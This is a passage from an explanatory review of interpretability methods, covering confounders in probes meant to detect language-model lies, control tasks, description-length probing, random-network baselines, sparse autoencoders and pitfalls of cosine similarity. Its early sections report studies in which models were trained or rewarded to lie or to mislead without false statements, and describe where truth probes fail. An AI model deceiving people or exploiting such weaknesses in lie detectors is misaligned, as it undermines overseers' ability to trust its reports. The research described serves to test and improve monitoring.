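Some failures are easy to understand from the training data. The two recipes that place facts after an instruction use only true facts, so truth never varies and the probe can learn only the effect of the instruction. It is less clear why a probe trained on plain statements about cities responds to brackets. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models learn honesty as one rule among others, so dishonesty and rule-breaking have similar representations. The probes may also track whether an answer is a good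 reply to its prompt, since using the wrong brackets is a mistake too. Under either explanation, a researcher couldn't have found the problem by reading the training sentences, which contain no formatting instructions.

The compliance result varies between models. Seven of the nine earlier probes scored below 0.5 on Gemma 3, but only four did on Gemma 4.

### Why a score near 0 is more informative than one near 0.5

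A simple model helps with reading these numbers. Let T be 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one, and let C be 1 when the accompanying concept, such as compliance, is present. Suppose the probe's score is

d(T + kC) + noise

where d is the strength of its response to truth, k is the relative weight of the other concept and the noise is normal with standard deviation 1. In ordinary data C equals T, so the average scores of true and false answers differ by (1 + k)d. In a reversed test set C equals 1 − T, and the difference is (1 − k)d. The noise in the difference between two scores has standard deviation √2, so

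AUROC in the reversed set = Φ((1 − k)d / √2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For ordinary data, 1 + k replaces 1 − k. With d = 4 the results are:

| Weight k of the other concept | AUROC, ordinary data | AUROC, reversed data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.921 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.002 |

A score of 0.5 could mean that the probe responds equally to both concepts and the responses cancel out, or that it responds to neither, perhaps because it reads the wrong token. A score of 0.002 means that the probe ranks almost every pair in the wrong order. Chance is an unlikely cause, because with 100 answers in each class it typically moves an AUROC of 0.5 by only about 0.04. The probe must therefore be picking up something that separates the two classes, and reversing its sign would give 0.998.

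High scores are also ambiguous, as they were for the mixture of sentiment and length in the film reviews. If d were 10 instead of 4, a probe with k = 0.5 would score almost exactly 1 on the reversed data. A perfect score therefore shows only that truth outweighs the other concept.

A score near 0 also doesn't show that the model has stopped representing the truth, even when the model has learned to deceive. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) rewarded Gemma 2 9B for telling an ally a secret bit and telling a rival the opposite. A truth probe fitted only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals at the final layer. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations.

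In the ally conversations, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so the labels can't determine which of them a probe learns. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. In a related experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, two probes were perfectly accurate on new ally conversations but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival conversations.

The probe fitted on both kinds of conversation had about twice as many examples, and fitting it required labelled lies, which someone monitoring a model may not have. The prompt also stated the secret bit, so the probe may have detected information retained from the prompt.

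### A probe trained to break the correlations

The new recipe in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* combines plain and negated statements in a chat, which one of the earlier recipes also uses, with questions that the model is instructed to answer wrongly. For example, the system prompt requires the answer "no" and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. In the training data, "yes" is labeled honest, although it disobeys the instruction and receives less than 1 percent of the model's combined probability for the two answers.

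The new recipe, which includes these questions, scored 0.976 on the shared-persona test and 1.000 on compliance, compared with 0.885 and 0.105 for the earlier recipe in a chat. The new recipe also includes a third topic, chemical symbols, but a version without it did equally well, so the improvement seems to come from breaking the correlations.

The perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are weaker evidence than they look, because the training data reversed the same two correlations. Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that these results mainly confirm that the training worked. The persona results are stronger evidence, because the probe's training data contained no personas. On the shared-persona test, the probe averaged 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4. It did worst on fictional worlds, scoring 0.693 on Gemma 3 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books.

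Passing the three tests doesn't guarantee success elsewhere. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000 on likelihood, 1.000 on persona belief and 0.990 on compliance, but only 0.171 on the shared-persona test. At least one other confounder must be affecting the result. It may come from the follow-up question, which the model answers while still in character, so a flat-earther who has just called the Earth round might well admit to lying. The persona-belief test might miss this effect because Nora's prompt describes a belief but leaves the model free to disagree with it. Nobody has tested this explanation.

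### Whose belief counts

The score of 0.171 is a failure only under a particular definition of lying. A lie is usually defined as a statement the speaker believes to be false, so the researcher has to decide what the model believes. Von Klinski and colleagues use the "default belief", meaning what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie, which they established by sampling five answers to each question. If they had used the persona's belief instead, every label would have flipped and the same probe would have scored 0.829.

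They justify their choice on safety grounds, since a falsehood can harm a user whether or not the model is in character. That is a good reason to want a detector for such falsehoods, but it doesn't show that the model has a single set of beliefs that stays the same across its roles.

The definition also reintroduces a confounder. The researchers discarded questions that the assistant answered incorrectly, so default belief and truth always match in their data, and a probe for either would get the same scores. To separate them, researchers would need questions on which the assistant consistently repeats a misconception.

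Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, face a similar difficulty with claims that people of a past era believed. They warn that their truth probe may track coherence or likelihood on these claims, because the claims are false but plausible. They also found that a probe separating "era-believed" from "era-false" statements was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe, and took this as evidence of two distinct properties. This evidence is fairly weak, because two nearly perpendicular directions can separate the same classes, as with the probes for following the system or the user.

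To check beliefs more directly, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to say the opposite of what they believed, and verified those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Every detector based on activations or token probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. A language model that read the reasoning still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected for beliefs that were readable there.

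Even a perfect probe for false statements would miss some deception, because a model can mislead without saying anything false. Berger (2026) tested three open models in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* and found that some can do this reliably. To detect it, a researcher needs labels for whether a statement misleads its reader, and a truth probe's training data has none.

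## Results obtained with random labels and untrained networks

A probe can score well even when the texts contain no confounded concept and the model has computed nothing relevant. The probe is a classifier, so with enough labelled examples it may learn the task on its own. The input may also already contain the information, since a word like "dreadful" marks a film review as negative before the first layer processes it. Researchers check for both problems by repeating the experiment with the model's supposed contribution removed, for instance by using random labels or an untrained network.

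### Control tasks

Much of the early work used part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out that a probe can learn to tag "walk" as a verb without any information about the word's role in the sentence. Hewitt and Liang devised a test for this kind of memorising in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each distinct word one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help to predict these tags, so a probe has to recognise each word and remember its tag, and it can only guess the tags of words that did not occur in training.

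Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on real tags − accuracy on random tags

Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe on ELMo, a language model from 2018, got 97.2% of real tags and 71.2% of random tags right, so its selectivity was 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0. A neural network probe with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8% right, for a selectivity of 4.5. Its slightly higher accuracy on real tags is weak evidence about ELMo, because its accuracy on random tags rose by 21.6 points. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on real tags by only 0.1 points.

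They also compared ELMo's two layers with an untrained network that received ELMo's word embeddings as input. The results for the linear probe were:

| Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

A probe on ELMo's second layer reaches 96.6 percent accuracy, hardly better than a probe on an untrained network. But a probe has more trouble recognising individual words from ELMo's second layer than from the untrained network, so it presumably relies on something ELMo learned about the words' roles to reach that accuracy.

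This argument is plausible, but it implies that selectivity depends on both the probe's ability to memorise and how clearly the activations show which word is present. The probe was the same in all three rows, yet its accuracy on random tags varied by more than ten points. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports the same difficulty. Accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the trained model with a random one, which could not happen if that accuracy depended only on the probe.

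### How much effort the probe needs

Accuracy shows how well a probe does at the end of training but not how hard the task was to learn. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, therefore measure how many bits it takes to send all the labels to someone who already has the activations. In their online code, the sender transmits the first t₁ labels without a model, at log₂ K bits each for K classes. Sender and receiver both train a probe on these labels and use it to encode the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue. A label to which the current probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so the total is

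L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1 | activations)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks.

For example, suppose there are 100 labels from two classes, and the first block of 10 takes 10 bits to encode. If the probe then gives each correct label a probability of 0.9, the other 90 take 0.152 bits each, for a total of 23.7 bits. Now suppose that with different activations the probe learns nothing until it has seen 50 labels. The next 40 labels then take one bit each and the last 50 take 7.6 bits altogether, for a total of 57.6 bits. Both probes end up predicting equally well, but the second needed many more examples.

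Voita and Titov found that a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on random tags (96.3 percent) than on real ones (93.7 percent) when trained on ELMo's word embeddings. Description length was greater for the random tags, at 302 kilobits compared with 173 for the real ones. On the first layer above the embeddings, the difference was larger, with 515 kilobits for the random tags and 96 for the real ones. Across ten versions of the probe on the word embeddings, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight cases and description length in none. A second code, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, gave similar results. Its training method removes units the probe doesn't need, and on the first layer it left hidden layers of 55 and 35 units for the real tags and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

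Description length separates trained from random networks more clearly than accuracy does. When Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word embeddings with random ones, tagging accuracy fell only from 97.8 to 95.7 percent, while the description length rose from 192 to 294 kilobits. With the embeddings alone, it was 462 kilobits, so even random layers helped, probably because they mix information about neighbouring words into each activation. Random layers did not help with deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, where the description length was 51 kilobits with the trained layer, 65 with the random one and 60 with the embeddings alone.

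### What a layer can add to its input

The claim that a layer "contains information" about a property has an exact meaning in information theory, and taken literally it makes probing look pointless. The mutual information between a tag T and an activation R is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag beforehand and H(T | R) is the uncertainty left once the activation is known. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that a model computes its activations from the sentence alone, so they cannot hold more information about the tag than the sentence S does:

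I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

If no two inputs produce the same activation, which is almost certain for vectors of real numbers, the activations keep all the information in the input. A film review's activations, for example, contain exactly as much information about its sentiment as its words do, and the same reasoning applies to the activations of a random network.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a probe that extracts information is no different from one that learns the task. Subtracting a probe's average prediction loss from H(T) gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a probe with lower loss gives a tighter bound. They therefore recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex, unlike Hewitt and Liang, who prefer selective probes.

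To put the result in context, they compare the activation with a stripped-down version c(R) that keeps the word and discards the rest of the sentence:

gain = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

For part of speech, BERT's estimated information gain over the control was positive in only five of eleven languages. Most words apparently have the same part of speech nearly everywhere, so context adds little. For grammatical relations between words, the gain was positive in every language analysed, but BERT had at most 12 percent more information than the control. The true gain cannot be negative, but the estimate can be, because it comes from comparing two imperfect probes. A weak probe on BERT's activations could therefore explain why some of the other six languages showed no gain for part of speech.

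The information-theoretic argument is correct, but most researchers who train probes want to know whether the model has put the information into a form that is easy to use. *Usable* information counts only what a chosen family of probes, such as linear ones, can extract. Unlike mutual information, it can grow from layer to layer. *Conditional probing* (2021) uses this measure to estimate what a layer adds to a baseline, such as the word embeddings. One probe receives both the baseline and the layer's activation, another receives only the baseline, and the difference in performance is the layer's contribution.

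Measuring how much a layer improves a probe that already has the baseline features can give a different answer from subtracting one ordinary probe's score from another's. Suppose a probe on the embeddings (the baseline) is 90 percent accurate, a probe on the layer 88 percent and a probe on both 96 percent. Subtracting the first score from the second gives −2 points, which makes the layer look worse than its input. But the joint probe is 6 points more accurate than the embedding probe, so the layer does add information, perhaps because it has gained context while losing some detail about the word itself. In the film-review study, the baseline could be the review's length and word counts.

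### Does any baseline settle the question?

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, argue that no existing baseline can show that a model represents grammar. Their context-only hypothesis is that a word's activation simply stores the neighbouring words, and the probe derives the grammar from those. To measure how much of this context BERT stores, they trained probes to predict a word's neighbours from its activation alone, with a vocabulary of 8,282 words. At layer 3, the probes predicted the next word correctly 62.3 percent of the time, compared with about 12 percent at most from the embedding layer. Accuracy was still 14.7 percent for words three positions away.

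A probe that beats random labels or isolated word embeddings could still be using information about neighbouring words, because neither baseline supplies it. A random network does supply it, but may preserve it less accurately than the trained model does. That difference alone could explain why a probe scores higher on the trained model.

Kunz and Kuhlmann also doubt that restricting the probe helps. If layer 6 of BERT made grammatical relations explicit, its advantage over the embeddings should be greatest when the probe has few training examples. But with up to 1,024 examples, probes on the embeddings named the relation between two words more accurately. The length of the vectors also mattered. ELMo's word embeddings did worse than its first layer at every training size. When the researchers repeated each embedding to double its length, the embeddings did better than the first layer with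 up to 2,048 examples. The repetition added no information, so comparisons based on small training sets partly reflect how the probe learns.

The best reply comes from a study in which the researchers knew exactly how the texts were produced. In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) trained a 350-million-parameter model on programs that steer a robot around a grid. Each training text gave the grid before and after the program but none of the states in between. Jin and Rinard then trained probes to read these intermediate states, such as the direction the robot was facing after the third command.

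The baseline used hidden states computed as if the commands had different meanings, with "turn right" turning the robot left, "turn left" moving it forward and "move" turning it right. The programs and the type of probe stayed the same, and the altered task is no harder than the real one. A probe that works out the states from stored commands should therefore do equally well with either set of meanings. If a probe does better with the real meanings, the advantage must come from what the model learned.

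Jin and Rinard state the requirement formally. Let acc(A, B) be the accuracy when the model trains on texts from world A and the probe predicts the states of world B. For a real world M, an altered world M′ is a valid baseline if

acc(M′, M′) ≥ acc(M, M) and acc(M, M′) ≥ acc(M′, M)

Exchanging the meanings of commands satisfies both conditions, because one set of meanings should be no easier for the language model than another. The researchers also don't need to train a second language model. They only have to run the probe twice on the first one and check that acc(M, M) exceeds acc(M, M′).

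Probes for the real meanings did beat the baseline. The non-linear probes beat it by 12 to 15 percentage points at steps where a training program could have ended, which are states the model had seen. At other steps the margin was only 4 to 7 points, even though raw accuracy was higher (52 to 58 percent, compared with 48 to 51), so ranking the two results by raw accuracy would have put them in the wrong order.

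The method requires knowing what the alternative world would be like, and for much of language nobody does. For example, it is hard to say what English texts would look like if "dog" were an adverb. The result also depends on which alternative is chosen. When Jin and Rinard exchanged only "left" and "right", the difference stayed near zero, which they attribute to the states being mostly mirror images of the real ones. They argue that one positive result with a valid baseline is enough, while a negative result proves nothing. This holds for exact measurements, but when measurements are noisy, trying several baselines raises the chance of a false positive.

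### The random-network test

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis falsely identified brain regions that responded to the people's emotions, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a similar check for language models by running the entire analysis on a network that cannot contain the mechanism in question.

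The researcher gives the network new random weights B times, trains a probe on each version and computes

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the real one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With B random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1). This is 0.048 for 20 networks, just enough for a single test at the usual 5 percent level, and 0.0099 for 100. A researcher who tests twelve layers and applies the simplest correction, dividing 0.05 by 12, needs at least 239 random networks.

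The researchers tried the test on three properties. The first was sentiment in 1,000 sentences from film reviews, which they probed using BERT's average activation at each layer. The probes did clearly better than chance at every layer, but the test could not distinguish BERT from 100 random versions of it at any layer. Random networks can do this well because they still give a word like "dreadful" much the same vector wherever it occurs. The average activation therefore reflects which words a sentence contains, and the probe can learn which words are common in positive reviews.

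For part of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks. The third test concerned a well-known claim by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark that language models contain linear representations of space and time, which many people took as evidence of a "world model". The researchers repeated one part of that work, in which a linear probe predicts a place's latitude and longitude from the activations for its name. They used Pythia-160m, a small open model, and measured success by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe explains. Even before the model had computed anything, its embeddings gave an R² of about 0.45, presumably because names from the same part of the world share many tokens.

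For the random networks in this test, the researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomised the layers above them. R² then fell to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained model's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations higher, but this mainly reflects how close together the random networks' scores were, since the researchers describe the trained layers' improvement as slight. The model seems to add some information about location in usable form, but most of what the probe reads is available from the names. Gurnee and Tegmark's main experiments used much larger models, for which the proportions may be different.

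### What failing the test means

Comparing a trained model with a random network measures only how much information the trained model adds, so a model that does no better may still represent the property. For part of speech, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns against concluding that the early and late layers lack the information. Much of it is present in the tokens and remains after they pass through random layers, so both networks have it.

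Comparison with random networks can also miss something that training added. For sentiment, BERT's advantage over the random networks was not significant, but it grew towards the later layers and might have been significant in a larger sample. Averaging over all tokens may also hide what the model represents at one of them. The test would work better with a task that a linear probe cannot solve from the words alone, such as classifying the sentiment of reviews in which "not" or sarcasm reverses the meaning of praise.

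Which explanation a test can exclude depends on what the null model leaves in place:

| Null model | What it keeps | Explanation ruled out if the real score is higher |
|---|---|---|
| labels shuffled across texts | activations and probe | the probe can fit any labels at all |
| one random label per word | identity of each word | the probe only memorised words |
| word embeddings alone | learned information about single words | single words are enough |
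| trained embeddings, random layers | the same, plus some mixing of words | mixing the words without learned layers is enough |
| all weights random | tokens and architecture | the text and the architecture are enough |
| altered meanings of commands | programs, model and difficulty | the probe worked out the states from the commands |

A trained model can outperform a fully random one because of its embeddings alone, so this comparison cannot support a claim about later layers. A fairer baseline for such a claim is a random model that keeps the trained embeddings, as in the test with place names. None of these checks rules out confounders in the texts, and a probe that detects review length might pass several of them.

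*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an explanation of a network can fail:

- **Estimation error:** the result changes with the random seed or the dataset, or the researcher ran many tests without correcting for their number.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits poorly, as when a linear probe looks for a property that the model represents non-linearly.
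- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The two nearly perpendicular probes for following the system or the user are an example, and so are two pathways in a network that each suffice to produce the same output.
- **Mismatch between measurement and claim:** the researcher measures whether a property is decodable and reports that the network computes it.

Ordinary statistical methods address estimation error, and comparisons with null models expose many mismatched claims. The paper treats non-identifiability as the deepest problem. Testing against random networks can't solve it, because two incompatible explanations may both outperform every random network.

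### Sparse autoencoders

Probes look for a property that the researcher has chosen in advance. Sparse autoencoders look for meaningful directions without any labels, on the theory that a model represents far more concepts than its activations have dimensions and uses only a few of them at a time. An autoencoder turns an activation x into a long list of numbers z, called latents, and then rebuilds the activation from them:

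z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here f sets most latents to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one latent. In the standard version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The squared term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the sum rewards using few latents. To find out what a latent responds to, researchers show a language model the texts that activate the latent most and ask for a short description. A language model then uses the description to predict which other texts activate the latent. If the predictions are accurate, researchers count the latent as interpretable.

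*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and to randomised versions of them. In some versions every weight was random, and in another the embeddings kept their trained values. The interpretability scores of trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model but differed more in smaller ones. A control that gave a token a new random vector each time it appeared scored near chance. The interpretability score therefore seems to require only that a token has the same vector each time it appears.

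The latents themselves did differ. For each one, Heap and colleagues calculated the share pₜ of its activation that fell on each token t, and from these the entropy

H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A latent that responds only to "river" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models. It tended to be lower in the random models and did not rise with depth, so their latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens. Such latents are easy to describe, which explains their good scores. However, high entropy does not prove that a latent represents an abstract concept, because entropy was also high in the control with random vectors.

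Heap and colleagues randomised the language model, whereas Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised only parts of the autoencoder. They first tested ordinary autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder explained 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right directions.

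Korznikov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Gemma-2-2B with some parts held at or near their random starting values. These baselines almost matched ordinary SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on how well single latents detect concepts such as sentiment (0.69 against 0.72). They also did as well at targeted edits, such as changing the country the model associates with Paris but not the language (0.73 against 0.72). The researchers present these results as a criticism of the tests, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

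The baseline that came closest overall was only partly random, because its directions could move during training as long as their cosine similarity with the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction r is almost perpendicular to any given concept direction c. But the vector 0.8r + 0.6c satisfies the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the concept, so training could still move the directions much closer to concepts. With fully frozen directions, the editing score was only 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary autoencoders. In another type of autoencoder, freezing the directions lowered the explained variance from 0.85 to 0.58. The exception was the test with single latents, where fully frozen directions reached 0.70, the same as trained ones, perhaps because some of the 73,728 latents will match almost any concept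 by chance.

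## Distances and angles between embeddings

A researcher can study a model's vectors without training a classifier, by measuring the distance or angle between two of them. Researchers often take a cosine near 1 as evidence that two words have similar meanings, and a cosine near 0 as evidence that two concepts are independent. But angles also depend on the number of dimensions, what all the vectors have in common, how often a word occurs, and the choice of coordinates.

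### Near-orthogonality as the default

In thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, whereas in a plane they are equally likely to form any angle. If we rotate the coordinates so that a fixed unit vector u lies along the first axis, the cosine between u and a random unit vector v is the first coordinate of v. The squares of v's d coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. For d = 4,096, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, and about 95 percent of random pairs have a cosine between −0.03 and 0.03.

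A cosine of 0.01 between two concept directions is no evidence that the model separates the concepts, but a small cosine may still be well above chance. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) compared the difference-of-means direction for a concept with the direction that most increases the probability of the concept's name. For emotions, the average cosine was 0.06 in one model and 0.09 in another. Unrelated directions typically have cosines of about ±0.017 in the first model and ±0.014 in the second, so the emotion cosines are several times larger than chance.

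The 1/√d rule assumes that vectors vary equally in all directions, which real activations do not. If λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction, the standard deviation of the cosine is roughly

√(Σ λᵢ²) / Σ λᵢ

If the activations have 4,096 dimensions but vary almost entirely within 100 of them, and equally in each, the cosine between unrelated activations has a standard deviation of about 0.1. A cosine of 0.15 would then be unremarkable, although it would be nearly ten standard deviations from zero if the activations varied equally in all 4,096 dimensions. Measuring the baseline on pairs of unrelated vectors from the same model is safer than calculating it from the number of dimensions.

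Subtracting the same baseline from two unrelated embeddings can also make them look related. Suppose a researcher computes difference-of-means directions for two concepts by subtracting a baseline average c from the concept averages a and b. If a, b and c are mutually perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between a − c and b − c is 0.5, because both contain −c. Gangloff avoids this by subtracting the average over all the concepts. Similarly, the cosine between a − c and c is −1/√2, or about −0.71, even though a and c are unrelated. This number matters in the dispute over hierarchies below.

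### A shared mean and a few large dimensions

Raw activations are often far from perpendicular because they share a large average. Write two activations as x = m + r and y = m + s, where m is the mean over all tokens and r and s are unrelated remainders of equal length. Then

cos(x, y) ≈ ‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + ‖r‖²)

The embeddings of unrelated tokens have a cosine similarity near 0.5 if the mean embedding accounts for half of each vector's squared length, and near 0.9 if it accounts for 90 percent.

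An embedding space is anisotropic if randomly chosen tokens have a high average cosine. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) asked which dimensions are responsible. A cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖‖v‖), so they measured each dimension's contribution by averaging its term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. They then removed the dimension with the largest contribution, recomputed the cosines, and checked how much of the variation in the original cosines the new ones explained.

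| Vectors | Average cosine | Share from one dimension | Variation explained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 82% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 57% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 12% |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3% | 99.8% |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 11% | 98.7% |

The first four models have 768 dimensions. In BERT's layer 11, removing one dimension almost completely changes which tokens look similar. In GPT-2, removing three dimensions lowers the last figure from 82 to 23 percent. Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word a single fixed vector, have no dimensions with such a large effect.

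The last two columns of the table measure different problems. A dimension with a large, constant value pushes every cosine towards 1 without changing which pairs are more similar than others. If a dimension instead averages zero but varies widely, it largely determines which pairs look similar without changing the average cosine.

Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether these dimensions affect the model's predictions as much as they affect the cosine. They set each dimension to zero in turn and measured how much the predictions changed. The dimensions that dominated the cosine did not have a similarly large effect on the predictions, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT's final layer. These dimensions correlated strongly with a token's position in the text and with punctuation, so a similarity analysis of raw activations may mostly compare the positions of words in their sentences.

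Centring, which subtracts the mean from every activation, removes the effect of a constant offset but does not help with a dimension that varies too much. Suppose 1,000 dimensions have mean 0 and variance 1, and another takes the values +100 and −100 equally often. Centring leaves that dimension unchanged because its mean is zero, yet it contributes about 10,000 of the 11,000 in squared length. Two unrelated tokens therefore have a cosine near 0.91 if their signs match in that dimension and near −0.91 if they don't. Standardising also divides each dimension by its standard deviation, which shrinks ±100 to ±1 and gives all dimensions equal weight. After Timkey and van Schijndel standardised the activations, cosines agreed better with people's judgements of word similarity, and the later layers no longer seemed worse than the earlier ones.

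Standardising gives every dimension equal weight, which is itself an assumption, and it enlarges dimensions that barely vary, whether or not the model uses them. If a conclusion holds under only one treatment of the dimensions, the researcher needs a reason for preferring that treatment that does not depend on the result.

### Word frequency

A word's frequency affects where its vectors lie and how widely they scatter. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) used pairs of sentences that share a word. Experts had labelled whether the word has the same meaning in both sentences. For example, "carry" has different meanings in "carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water". For each sentence in a pair, they averaged the word's activations over BERT's last four layers, then computed the cosine between the two averaged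 vectors. They also estimated how often the word had occurred in BERT's training data.

Frequent words had lower cosines, both in pairs with the same meaning and in pairs with different meanings. Frequency explained 13 to 14 percent of the variation in cosine within each group. The effect remained after controlling for the number of dictionary senses, part of speech and whether the word had the same form in both sentences. The cosine cut-off that best separated the two groups was 0.8. Among the tenth of examples with the most frequent words, experts had labelled 54 percent as having the same meaning, but only 25 percent were above the cut-off.

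The activations of frequent words are more spread out. Zhou and colleagues took ten occurrences of each of 39,621 words and computed the radius of the smallest sphere that contained all ten activations. The radius correlated at 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. Frequent words also tend to have more senses, but frequency still helped predict the radius in a regression that included the number of senses.

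Adding word frequency to a regression does not fix the problem. On a second dataset, cosine alone explained 44.3 percent of the variation in people's similarity ratings, and cosine and frequency together explained 44.6 percent. Researchers are better off comparing words of similar frequency instead.

*Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016) describes how, in fixed word vectors, words of similar frequency end up closer together than their meanings justify. Frequency is also easy to recover from larger models. A linear regression on the embeddings or unembeddings of many open models, from GPT-2 to models with 70 billion parameters, predicts a token's log frequency with a correlation of around 0.9. Any two groups of words that differ in frequency will therefore differ along the direction the regression finds. Zhou and colleagues note that the frequency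 of a country's name is highly correlated with its GDP, so a direction that seems to separate rich countries from poor ones may instead separate common names from rare ones.

A related problem is that in high dimensions some points become hubs, which are among the nearest neighbours of very many other points. Suppose the points have d independent coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared distance from a point x to a random other point averages ‖x‖² + d. Most points have ‖x‖² close to d, so nearly all distances are close to √(2d), and a point slightly nearer the centre than usual is slightly nearer to the other points on average. It can then appear in many lists of neighbours without being especially similar to the points those lists belong to.

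In *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) looked for hubs in five models with about 7 billion parameters each. For each model, they used 50,000 short passages from each of three text collections, and counted a point as a hub if it was among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 other points.

In one experiment, a passage's neighbours were the model's ten most probable next tokens, and the hubs were tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma. These hubs were useful for prediction. On passages from one collection, Pythia's top prediction was right 39 percent of the time when it was a hub and 28 percent when it was not. The hubs also depended on the text. How often they appeared as neighbours correlated at 0.71 with their frequency in the same collection, but at only 0.25 with their frequency in a collection of books.

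For Euclidean distance between passages, the hubs were neighbours of passages with unrelated meanings. Between unembeddings, the hubs were mostly junk, such as long runs of spaces or the placeholder "madeupword0000", and did not correlate with frequency. A researcher who lists a token's nearest neighbours to show what it means should check whether the same neighbours also appear for unrelated tokens.

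### The choice of coordinates

Even a perfect measurement of an angle may say little about the model, because the angle depends on coordinates that the output does not determine. Let A be any invertible matrix, and replace every unembedding u by Au and every final activation h by (A⁻¹)ᵀh. The score of each token is unchanged:

(A⁻¹)ᵀh · Au = hᵀA⁻¹Au = h · u

For example, let two tokens have unembeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular, and let the final activation be (2, 3). The scores are 2 and 3. Let A add the second coordinate of a vector to the first. The unembeddings become (1, 0) and (1, 1), whose cosine is 0.71, and the activation becomes (2, 1). The scores are still 2 and 3, so the probabilities do not change.

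Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, conclude that there is no special reason to measure meaning with the ordinary inner product. They propose using an inner product that makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently, which they call being causally separable. Language and gender are causally separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word cannot change in both ways at once.

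To turn this principle into a formula, they assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept tells us nothing about its value on a separable one. Knowing that a word is French, for instance, reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Under this assumption, one suitable inner product is

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

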